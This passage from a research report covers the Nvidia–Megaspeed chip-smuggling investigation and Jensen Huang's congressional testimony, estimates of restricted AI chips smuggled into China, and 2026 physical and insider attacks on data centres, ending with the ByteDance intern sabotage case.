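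If a customer can choose which boxes an inspector opens, a successful inspection is weak evidence about the rest. But a data centre may refuse access for security or commercial reasons, so a refusal does not prove smuggling. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed sent chips to China and was still investigating the company and its affiliates.

Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, claims that Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia's ban, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). He also asked whether the ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors, so a ban on the parent company alone could have been easy to avoid.

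### Why the government waited

BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, seventeen months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said four agencies had for months wanted the company listed, but that the decision belonged to the Commerce Department. Commerce's joint statement with the Justice Department did not explain the delay.

BIS can send a supplier an "is informed" letter, telling it that it needs a licence to ship to a particular customer. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia told the *Financial Times* it had blocked Megaspeed voluntarily, without receiving such a letter. This helps Nvidia's defence, but the request for sales records in May 2025 had already shown that investigators were interested in Megaspeed.

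The American and Singaporean investigations both ran into difficulties. In August 2025, after the Commerce Department's investigators had declined to meet him, Teter contacted them and said a senior official had led him to think Nvidia could speak to them. According to a *New York Times* report repeated by RedState, the Justice Department later asked the investigators to pause their work. The Commerce Department says its agents followed procedure. Singaporean authorities held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while they sought American help in tracing servers. Two unnamed sources described that help as limited.

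The delay became a political scandal in November 2026, when news organisations reported that Jensen Huang had a relationship with Alice Huang, whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. That suspicion is unproven. According to MeriTalk, CNN described disagreement among officials, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not reached a conclusion. Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was a spy and gave her no confidential information. He resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November after President Trump intervened. He later told senators that he had resigned over a breach of Nvidia's code of conduct, so his departure is not evidence that the company broke export law.

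BIS published the Entity List decision hours after his reinstatement. It added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other organisations, including a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which denied ever diverting restricted chips. BIS cited a "significant risk" that these organisations were or would become involved in diversion, a much lower standard than the proof required in a criminal trial.

McGuire argues that the listing has almost no effect because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan and BIS left out "Footnote 4", a label that extends a listing to foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, because a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. If so, Megaspeed needs a licence for those chips, which officials will presumably refuse, but it may still be able to get weaker chips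 made abroad.

### Nvidia's denials

Huang told reporters in Taipei on 17 May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. He later testified that he had learned in 2024 of the federal investigation into Megaspeed. An investigation is not proof of diversion, but he did not mention it, and his listeners would have wanted to know. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records that same May, and Nvidia banned Megaspeed in June.

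He also argued that the newest systems were too large to smuggle, because a full rack of Grace Blackwell chips weighs nearly two tons. The argument does not apply to servers with eight H100s, which are far lighter and which ordinary freight companies can carry.

On another occasion, Huang said that Nvidia had "repeatedly tested and sampled data centers around the world and found no diversion". Such checks can miss smuggling if a customer hides the fact that machines are missing. Dan Traficonte, an expert on technology competition at Northeastern University, told CBS News that diversion could have happened even if Nvidia did everything it could to prevent it.

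In December 2025 the news site The Information reported that smugglers were equipping data centres abroad, letting inspectors see them, then dismantling them and sending the servers to China. Nvidia said it had seen no proof of this and called such smuggling "farfetched". The following week, two brokers were preparing dummy servers for an American inspection, according to the Super Micro indictment.

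### The admission

On 1 December 2026 Huang spent nearly 12 hours in a closed interview with two House committees. He said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China and that Nvidia had complied with export law. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted. The committee's Republican majority said he had refused to answer when asked whether he stood by his earlier denials.

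Two days later, he answered publicly, telling the Senate Banking Committee that he regretfully believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026). He blamed "sources of leakages" in a long supply chain and said the smuggling happened somewhere among the customers of Nvidia's customers, without Nvidia's knowledge.

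The admission is more credible than the denials because it goes against Nvidia's interests. But Huang did not say how many chips were smuggled or who moved them. He also said that Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's affiliates from the news, so some of what he knew may have come from the same reports that senators were asking him about. Two defendants in the smuggling cases had already pleaded guilty, so a complete denial would have been very hard to sustain.

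Sworn testimony is most useful for establishing what executives knew and when, because lying to Congress is a crime and company records can expose a lie. A false claim not to remember is much harder to expose. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang did not recall or know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks Nvidia had made on the company or why the sales had stopped. Two days later he gave senators an explanation for ending the sales, when he described the unopened boxes. He may have refreshed his memory in between, or he may have been evasive in the first interview.

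Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang raises a compliance problem whether or not she had any link to Chinese intelligence, because it continued after he learned that Nvidia had stopped selling to her company, and he did not report it to the board or the government. He said Nvidia's business staff had managed the Megaspeed account, but he also said she had called him for help when Singaporean authorities detained her, according to KIOS's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. She later asked him for a job at Nvidia. He had his team speak to her, but Nvidia did not hire her.

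### Who ran compliance

Teter testified to the two House committees on 2 December, between Huang's two appearances. Lawmakers said Huang had described Teter as responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he was not in charge of it. Dent (2026) reports in *US lawmakers say NVIDIA lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang's testimony* that, according to Meeks, Teter's account was that nobody was really in charge. Teter also told them about Alice Huang's request for a job, which Meeks said Jensen Huang had not mentioned the day before.

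These early accounts of the closed sessions come from politicians who were criticising Nvidia, and a full transcript might show less of a contradiction. A general counsel can decide to ban a customer without running the compliance department day to day. But if neither Huang nor Teter thought he was in charge, it is unclear who at Nvidia would have followed up when Megaspeed restricted inspections, or checked that its subsidiaries could not keep buying.

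Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* reports that the chief security officer will report directly to Huang. Nvidia will also require customers to use software that tracks its chips. The new staff could make it clearer who must act on a warning, but they will still depend on server makers and distributors for information about many buyers.

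The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas in its smuggling investigations, according to an unnamed person quoted in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). The person said the department did not regard Nvidia as a target. Scott has ordered the Commerce Department to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro, and has asked for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025. The House Intelligence Committee has asked Huang to appear at a classified hearing on 9 December, and Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee in a closed session on 17 December.

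## Estimates: how many restricted chips China has obtained

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing power, has published the most detailed estimate of how many AI chips smugglers have taken into China, and no government has published a count. *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total at about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI worked mainly from indictments and news reports, so its result depends heavily on how much smuggling prosecutors and journalists have missed.

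### Shipments that do not match

Smuggled chips usually pass through a third country, so researchers can estimate smuggling by comparing the chips that entered that country with the chips installed there. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Jensen Huang told senators that new servers can stay in their boxes for months, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Epoch AI's estimate therefore ranges from none to all of the difference of about 50,000 GPUs having reached China.

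Trade statistics allow a similar comparison, because the exporting and importing countries both record the same shipment. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smugglers have to deceive Malaysian customs officers but have less reason to deceive Chinese customs officers, because China does not forbid the trade. If a server costs $300,000 to $400,000 and holds eight chips, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for 64,000 to 85,000 chips.

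Such gaps can also have innocent causes. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where the goods are going. A server built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong may therefore appear in China's figures for imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for exports to China.

Exports to a transit country are, on their own, weak evidence of how many chips reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan sent Malaysia $1.87 billion worth of computer systems in March 2025, more than four times as much as a year earlier. Some of the systems may have gone on to China, but Malaysia was also building data centres, and buyers were hurrying to import chips before the diffusion rule took effect.

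Researchers who count only shipments they can document get far smaller numbers. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the trade. They would not include chips smuggled under false descriptions.

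Seizures also give exact counts, but nobody can scale them up to a total without knowing what share of shipments officers catch. Malaysian officers found 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. They seized another 30 in October, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). At eight chips per server, the two seizures would total 816 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that the authorities have not disclosed the chips' type or final destination.

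### Chips on sale and in use

Dealers in China have to advertise, which makes them easier to find than smugglers. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, reports 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. From the listings that gave a quantity, the researchers calculated a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Several dealers may advertise the same chips, or dealers may advertise chips they don't yet have.

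Epoch AI estimates dealer sales by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The two lowest values give fewer than 8,000 chips and the two highest give 1.8 million. Seventy-five dealers selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000. Epoch AI then adds chips that buyers import without a dealer, which it assumes are about 18% of the total.

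Researchers can also estimate how much computing power Chinese companies must have used to train their models and serve their customers, then check whether known supplies are enough. CNAS reports that only two of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 with published hardware details were trained on Chinese chips. It also cites a Chinese start-up founder who estimated in 2024 that the country had more than 100,000 H100s. If he was right, smugglers must have brought in almost all of them. But estimates based on demand don't directly establish how a developer got its chips, since the developer may have bought them before the restrictions or rented them abroad.

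### From $510 million to a number of chips

In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China in a few weeks of 2025. The number of chips this represents depends on the price per server. The shipments would have included 1,275 servers at $400,000 each, or 1,700 at $300,000 each. With eight chips in each server, they would have contained between 10,200 and 13,600 chips.

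Known prices vary but are roughly consistent with this assumption. The H100 servers in the Los Angeles indictment cost about $280,000 each. CNAS cites a Chinese customer's order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $400,000 per eight chips. The servers seized in Malaysia were worth about $180,000 each in June 2026 and $407,000 each in October. Some of the variation arises because the prices come from different points in the supply chain. Epoch AI says smuggled servers can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charged.

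The next step is to convert the chips into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does this by dividing a chip's maximum 8-bit speed, without the sparsity shortcut, by that of an H100. An A100 counts as about 0.32, an H200 as 1 and a B200 as about 2.5. The Super Micro indictment does not break down the $510 million worth of servers by chip type.

| Chips in the servers | H100-equivalents at $400,000 a server | H100-equivalents at $300,000 a server |
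|---|---|---|
| All H100s or H200s | 10,200 | 13,600 |
| Half of them B200s | 17,850 | 23,800 |
| All B200s | 25,500 | 34,000 |

The type of chip therefore affects the estimate more than the price does, although the two are linked because newer servers usually cost more. The amount of money affects it more than either. Epoch AI's list of cases includes the full $2.5 billion that the Southeast Asian buyer spent. Epoch AI converts this into about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, for a total of 141,000 H100-equivalents. That is almost 14 times the lowest figure in the table. Using $2.5 billion instead of $510 million multiplies the estimate by about 4.9, the mix of chips by 1.75, and a lower price of about $250,000 a server by 1.6.

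Neither sum of money is certain. In its simulation, Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth arrived.

### The estimates for 2024 and 2025

In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that only hundreds of restricted chips, or possibly a few thousand, would reach China that year. Chinese companies could still buy the A800 and H800 legally for most of 2023, so they had less reason to smuggle. CNAS expected larger operations to follow.

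CNAS's 2025 report estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks random values for the uncertain quantities and calculates the total each time. The simulation covered two kinds of smuggler. Some use shell companies to buy small batches from dealers abroad, while others set up real cloud companies, buy large numbers of servers and send some of them to China. CNAS had to guess how many of these cloud companies existed and how much they ordered.

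ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published its estimate in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in spring 2026. The article takes CNAS's figure of 140,000 chips for 2024, treats each chip as equal to an H100, and adds its own simulation for 2025. Its median for 2025 was initially 240,000 H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk raised it by 30%, to 312,000, in response to news of the Super Micro indictment.

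Epoch AI's report followed in April. It estimates that smugglers moved 169,000 chips in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025. Measured in H100-equivalents, the amount tripled, from 159,000 to 480,000, because about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Number of front companies and size of their orders |
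| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | CNAS's figure for 2024 is about right |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Share of diversion that becomes public |

Epoch AI combined two calculations. The first starts from 12 reported cases of diversion, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. They assumed that about a quarter of diversion becomes public, but that the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. They based this partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be about as hard to detect as chip smuggling.

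The estimated total depends heavily on what share of smuggling the known cases represent. By a rough calculation, those cases add up to about 153,000 H100-equivalents, using the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for Super Micro and Megaspeed and reducing every case by a fifth to allow for inaccurate reporting. If they are a quarter of all smuggling, the total is about 610,000. If they are 80%, it is 190,000, and if they are 10%, it is 1.5 million. Leaving out Megaspeed only lowers the 610,000 estimate to about 430,000.

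Epoch AI's second calculation, based on dealers in China, gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the calculation based on diversion cases.

### Do the methods agree?

The two calculations give ranges that overlap widely, and both put the likely total in the hundreds of thousands. But they are not independent. Five of the smuggling cases appear in both sets of evidence, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about dealers' sales largely from CNAS. ChinaTalk's estimate also starts from CNAS's. If journalists exaggerated the trade in 2024, all three estimates could be too high. Epoch AI averaged the two calculations and got a narrower range than either has alone, but the narrower range is justified only to the extent that their errors are unrelated.

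It is also easy to count the same chips twice, for example by adding the *Financial Times*' billion dollars' worth to the Super Micro servers. Epoch AI avoids this by treating diversion and resale as two measurements of one flow. Epoch AI describes its published chip-ownership totals as excluding smuggled chips, but its *Changelog* (2026) records that it added them to the China figures on 30 April 2026. Adding another 660,000 to the later figures therefore counts the smuggled chips twice.

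Customs data provide a more independent check. The gap between Chinese and Malaysian records supports an estimate of tens of thousands of chips through one route over two years, which is consistent with hundreds of thousands across all routes but does not prove it. Epoch AI's separate analysis of customs and production records suggests that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, about 3% of the world total, narrows the gap between the two results, though they cover different periods.

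The demand-side estimate is limited evidence about smuggling. In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino estimated from the needs of Chinese models that China had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly ChinaTalk's own total from supply. The two authors compared results only after finishing. But smuggled chips make up just 452,000 of the supply total, so even if there were none, the remaining 2.4 million would still be well within ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

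In a comment on the ChinaTalk article, a reader cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). That equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials measured it at 16-bit precision, or 800,000 if they used 8-bit. The higher figure is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China, but it too could be correct whether or not many of the chips were smuggled.

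Smugglers very likely moved at least tens of thousands of chips. The best estimate is hundreds of thousands, but it depends on assumptions about hidden cases that nobody has been able to test.

### Where China's computing power comes from

ChinaTalk is the only one of the three to estimate every main source of computing power, including chips abroad that Chinese companies rent.

| Source | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of total |
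|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Rented chips abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |

Epoch AI claims that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's computing power, compared with 16% in ChinaTalk's estimate. Most of the difference arises because Epoch AI leaves out rented chips. Excluding them from ChinaTalk's estimate raises the smuggled share to 25%, and also using Epoch AI's figure for smuggled chips raises it to 33%.

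The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales to investors. About half of it comes from roughly 1.5 million H20s. These count as only 224,000 H100s, although ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for running models. Smuggled chips are therefore less important for running models than for training them. CNAS found the same pattern for 2024, estimating that smuggled chips provided 6% of the computing power China acquired for running models and 10% of what it acquired for training them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a new index, published in November 2026, that also accounts for memory and the links between chips.

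Rental is the largest source and, in ChinaTalk's view, the most uncertain. ChinaTalk counted reported projects, including a large cluster in Malaysia linked to ByteDance and Oracle, and added an allowance for unknown ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that, of the chips sold between 2022 and 2025, the equivalent of about 9 million H100s are available to rent commercially, which sets an upper limit. ChinaTalk's median would be 11% of that. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training, because data takes longer to travel to distant data centres. This objection is weak because a company can move its training data once, as engineers did when they carried hard drives to Malaysia.

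Huawei provides most Chinese-made computing power. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 AI chips in 2025. The research firm IDC counted 812,000 shipments, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. The Council on Foreign Relations had earlier calculated that even if Huawei made 800,000 chips, double the highest public estimate at the time, it would produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia.

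Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That would exceed Epoch's median estimate for all chips smuggled into China through the end of 2025. Legal imports may not grow as quickly. The United States approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies in May 2026, but the deals stalled while the buyers waited for Beijing's permission, according to Forkast.

Smugglers could still matter to Chinese developers that want the best hardware. One B200 has about five times the 8-bit speed of Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, and works with Nvidia's more mature software. A developer can train the same model with far fewer B200s than Ascend 950s, if it can keep them working. ChinaTalk says it is unclear how well engineers outside Nvidia can repair large clusters, and its total includes chips that may already have burnt out. Even with the repair shops in Shenzhen,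 a smuggled chip probably spends more time out of use than one Nvidia supports.

Some computing power counted as Chinese-made also depends on foreign parts. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, some of which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips Huawei makes in 2026 will use stockpiled or smuggled memory. Stopping server smuggling would not affect this supply, because memory can enter China separately and go into chips that nobody counts as smuggled.

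## Incident reports: attacks on data centres and GPU clusters

In 2026, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the Persian Gulf, and Russia and Ukraine struck each other's data centres. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes physical attacks of this kind as new that year. Attacks from inside a company or over the internet are older, but few are publicly known, because tampering with software or memory leaves no visible physical damage.

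### The Amazon strikes

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began their strikes on Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026), which cites AWS's public status page.

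The strikes started fires and the authorities cut the power, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. The water used to put out the fires did further damage. An internal AWS document, obtained by Business Insider and summarised in Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, lists 14 racks (cabinets of servers) out of service at the worst-hit site and five more affected by drones or water. It describes an indirect hit and a smaller fire at the second UAE site, which does not match the public account of two direct hits. A large data centre has hundreds of racks or more, so if the count is complete, most of the outage came from the loss of power and cooling rather than from destroyed computers.

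Customers lost access to rented servers, file storage and databases. Banking apps and company systems across the region stopped working. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its systems to another region overnight and reported full service the next day.

AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate sites with their own power and cooling, typically within about 100 kilometres of each other. A customer who uses two zones can keep working through a fire or flood in one. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* that AWS admitted the strikes had damaged several zones and exceeded what its services were designed to withstand.

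More than six months later, both regions were still mostly unusable. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 130 disrupted services at the UAE facility and 140 in Bahrain, with only five restored at each. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS said on 15 September it could not recover data that customers had kept only in one of its three UAE zones. It had also run out of ways to recover data left in Bahrain. AWS has not said how many customers lost data permanently. Some customers may have had no lawful way to keep a copy abroad, because Gulf states often require companies to store data inside the country. The UAE has since let some organisations move their data.

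### Was Amazon the target?

It was unclear at first whether Iran had meant to hit the data centres. AWS initially reported only that "objects" had struck one of them, and the damage in Bahrain came from a strike nearby. Iran launched more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE during the war, and some would have hit buildings it had not targeted.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said the sites supported enemy intelligence work, according to The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare*. A claim made after the event is weak evidence of intent, because a government at war gains from presenting a lucky hit as planned, but Iran's later actions fit the claim. The Guards published lists of technology companies and sites they might attack, and the Bahrain region was affected again by drone activity on 24 March and a fire on 1 April. On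 21 July, Iran hit an Amazon data centre in Bahrain with missiles. Iranian state media said the site had been "destroyed", according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, and CNN reports that satellite images showed extensive damage.

Iran said it struck Amazon's Bahrain site in July because Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence. Amazon shares a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but this does not prove that the Bahrain site held military data. Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, told CNN that one data centre can serve military and commercial customers at the same time. The United States also attacked a data centre in Iran. By early August, the two countries had hit at least five data centres, according to CNN.

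### Cloud sites and AI clusters

The Amazon sites were general cloud facilities, although many headlines called them AI data centres. There are no reports that the strikes interrupted the training of a large model. The strikes show that cheap drones can close a modern data centre for months, but they provide little evidence about how a large AI cluster would fare.

An AI cluster is usually much bigger than an ordinary cloud data centre, which makes it easier to hit. The Wall Street Journal cites an estimate that each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion, mostly because of the chips. Cloud customers mainly need their data, which they can copy in advance. An AI developer can also regularly save its half-trained weights somewhere else, so it might lose only a few hours of training in a strike if it had another cluster available. But it cannot make spare copies of the chips. It would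 have to queue for new ones, and a developer in a country under export controls might not be able to replace them legally at all.

### The effect on Gulf AI projects

The most prominent AI project in the Gulf is a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI was due to be the first tenant and eventually take 20% of the capacity, but in September it still had not signed a lease, according to people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. ABNA, an Iranian news agency, reports in *İran, BAE ve Bahreyn'deki Amazon merkezini vurmuştu* that the project has been suspended completely. The Journal says only that the deal appears to have stalled, and OpenAI has not explained why. The war is an obvious reason for delay, but a lease of that size could also stall over money or chip supply.

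UAE officials are considering changes including underground buildings, drone defences and a network of smaller sites across the country. Spreading the chips across sites would limit what one strike could destroy, but it would also make it harder to train a single model on all of them, because they exchange data constantly and work best close together.

EnterpriseAM reports that by late October analysts had seen no broad stoppages across more than $100 billion of large AI construction projects in the Gulf. Some projects were late, partly because of the closure of the Strait of Hormuz and partly because of a global equipment shortage. Microsoft was building a 200-megawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, and both Microsoft and Amazon still planned to open sites in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year.

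Insurance is now more expensive and sometimes unavailable, which affects future projects more than those already under construction. Iran has also kept up its threats. In October Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of its parliament, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish governments and investors that help AI companies involved in attacks on Iran.

### Strikes in Russia and Ukraine

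Russia began a campaign against Ukrainian data centres on 23 September 2026. By 8 October, it had damaged or destroyed sites belonging to at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). Russia's defence ministry said the sites processed intelligence for the Ukrainian army. Cyprus Mail's *Drones hit Yandex site in first major attack on Russian data hub* (2026) reports that one attack temporarily cut off internet access for 100,000 households.

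Ukraine then attacked Yandex, Russia's leading internet and AI company. On 8 October drones set fire to its data centre in Sasovo, which housed two of its three supercomputers for training AI models. The data centre stands on the grounds of a machine-tool factory that supplies the arms industry, but the factory is unlikely to have been the target, because two more strikes hit Yandex sites in Kaluga and Vladimir within three days. When asked about Sasovo, President Volodymyr Zelensky had also said that Ukraine was answering Russian attacks on data centres in kind, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox’* (2026).

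| Date in 2026 | Site | Attacker | What the site was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Three Amazon sites, UAE and Bahrain | Iran (claimed) | General cloud services |
| 21 July | Amazon site, Bahrain | Iran (claimed) | General cloud services |
| From 23 September | Sites of at least eight companies, Ukraine | Russia (claimed) | Web hosting and telecommunications |
| 8–11 October | Three Yandex sites, Russia | Ukraine (first strike acknowledged by Zelensky) | Cloud services and three AI supercomputers |
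| 14 October | Unfinished Sberbank site, Russia | Ukraine (no official comment) | Planned supercomputer |

The Yandex strikes are the closest case so far to a military attack on AI training, but AI was probably not the only aim. The Kaluga site, Yandex's largest, housed none of the three supercomputers. Both countries had already been attacking refineries, ports and warehouses, and the strikes on Yandex took down railway, banking and news websites.

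Accounts differ on whether the supercomputers were damaged. Four specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026) were convinced that Yandex had lost a lot of computing capacity, because soot can short-circuit or corrode electronics the flames never reach. They thought cleaning could take months and replacing Nvidia chips could take years. On 26 October, Yandex said that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026).

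The specialists apparently had not seen the machines, and Yandex has customers and shareholders to reassure. Yandex also acknowledged in its statement that the supercomputers were not yet running again. Satellite images of the old buildings cannot settle the matter if the machines have been moved. A better test will be whether Yandex keeps training its own new models.

The machines were small by international standards. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* notes that the most powerful one ranked 19th in the world in 2021 but has since fallen to 101st. According to specifications published in 2021, all three together had about 3,800 A100s, equal to roughly 1,200 H100s, which is less than 1% of the number of H100s in xAI's Colossus in mid-2025. Losing them would still hurt Russia, which cannot legally buy replacements.

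Yandex has been more open about its customers' losses. In November it said it could not restore 2.84% of the customer data in its cloud, because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). By 2 December it had restored access to 99.99% of files on its consumer storage service, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

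On 14 October drones attacked a data centre that the state-owned bank Sberbank was building in Balakovo. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026) reports that photographs suggest damage to the building. The data centre was meant to house a supercomputer worth 500 billion roubles, or about $6 billion. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones reportedly hit Sberbank data center in Russia* reports that the bank said its services were normal, but that users complained of faults in its AI assistant, GigaChat. The unfinished building is unlikely to have been running GigaChat, so any faults probably had another cause. Vedomosti also lists an attack on 18 October on a site of the internet company VK.

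### Arson, plots and protest

Outside these wars, the documented attacks are few and small. In 2021 a Texan, Seth Pendley, was sentenced to ten years in prison for a plot to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia. He hoped to disable much of the internet and had tried to buy explosives from an undercover FBI agent. His motive was hostility to the government and had nothing to do with AI.

Two incidents in 2026 had a clearer connection with AI. In January, arsonists burned electricity cables in Berlin, cutting power to about 45,000 households. A far-left group claimed the attack in a letter and complained about AI's energy use, although the fire damaged the public grid, not a data centre. In April, police in San Francisco arrested a man accused of throwing a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then threatening to burn down the company's headquarters.

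Lawful protest has affected data centres far more than arson has. Between May 2024 and March 2025, residents used planning hearings, petitions and lawsuits to help block or delay $64 billion worth of projects in the United States, according to Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition. Counting these campaigns together with arson would greatly exaggerate the amount of sabotage.

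Data-centre fires can also be accidental. In September 2025, a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre destroyed about 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no backup.

### The ByteDance intern

The best-known case of insider sabotage happened at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had disrupted a training run on more than 8,000 GPUs and caused tens of millions of dollars in damage.

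ByteDance confirmed the attack but said the figures circulating online about its scale were seriously exaggerated. It said that an intern on its advertising technology team had maliciously interfered with model training for a research project, and that it had dismissed him in August. The company also said the incident did not affect its commercial products or large language models. According to an internal notice reported in the Chinese press, the intern tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team shared out its computing resources.

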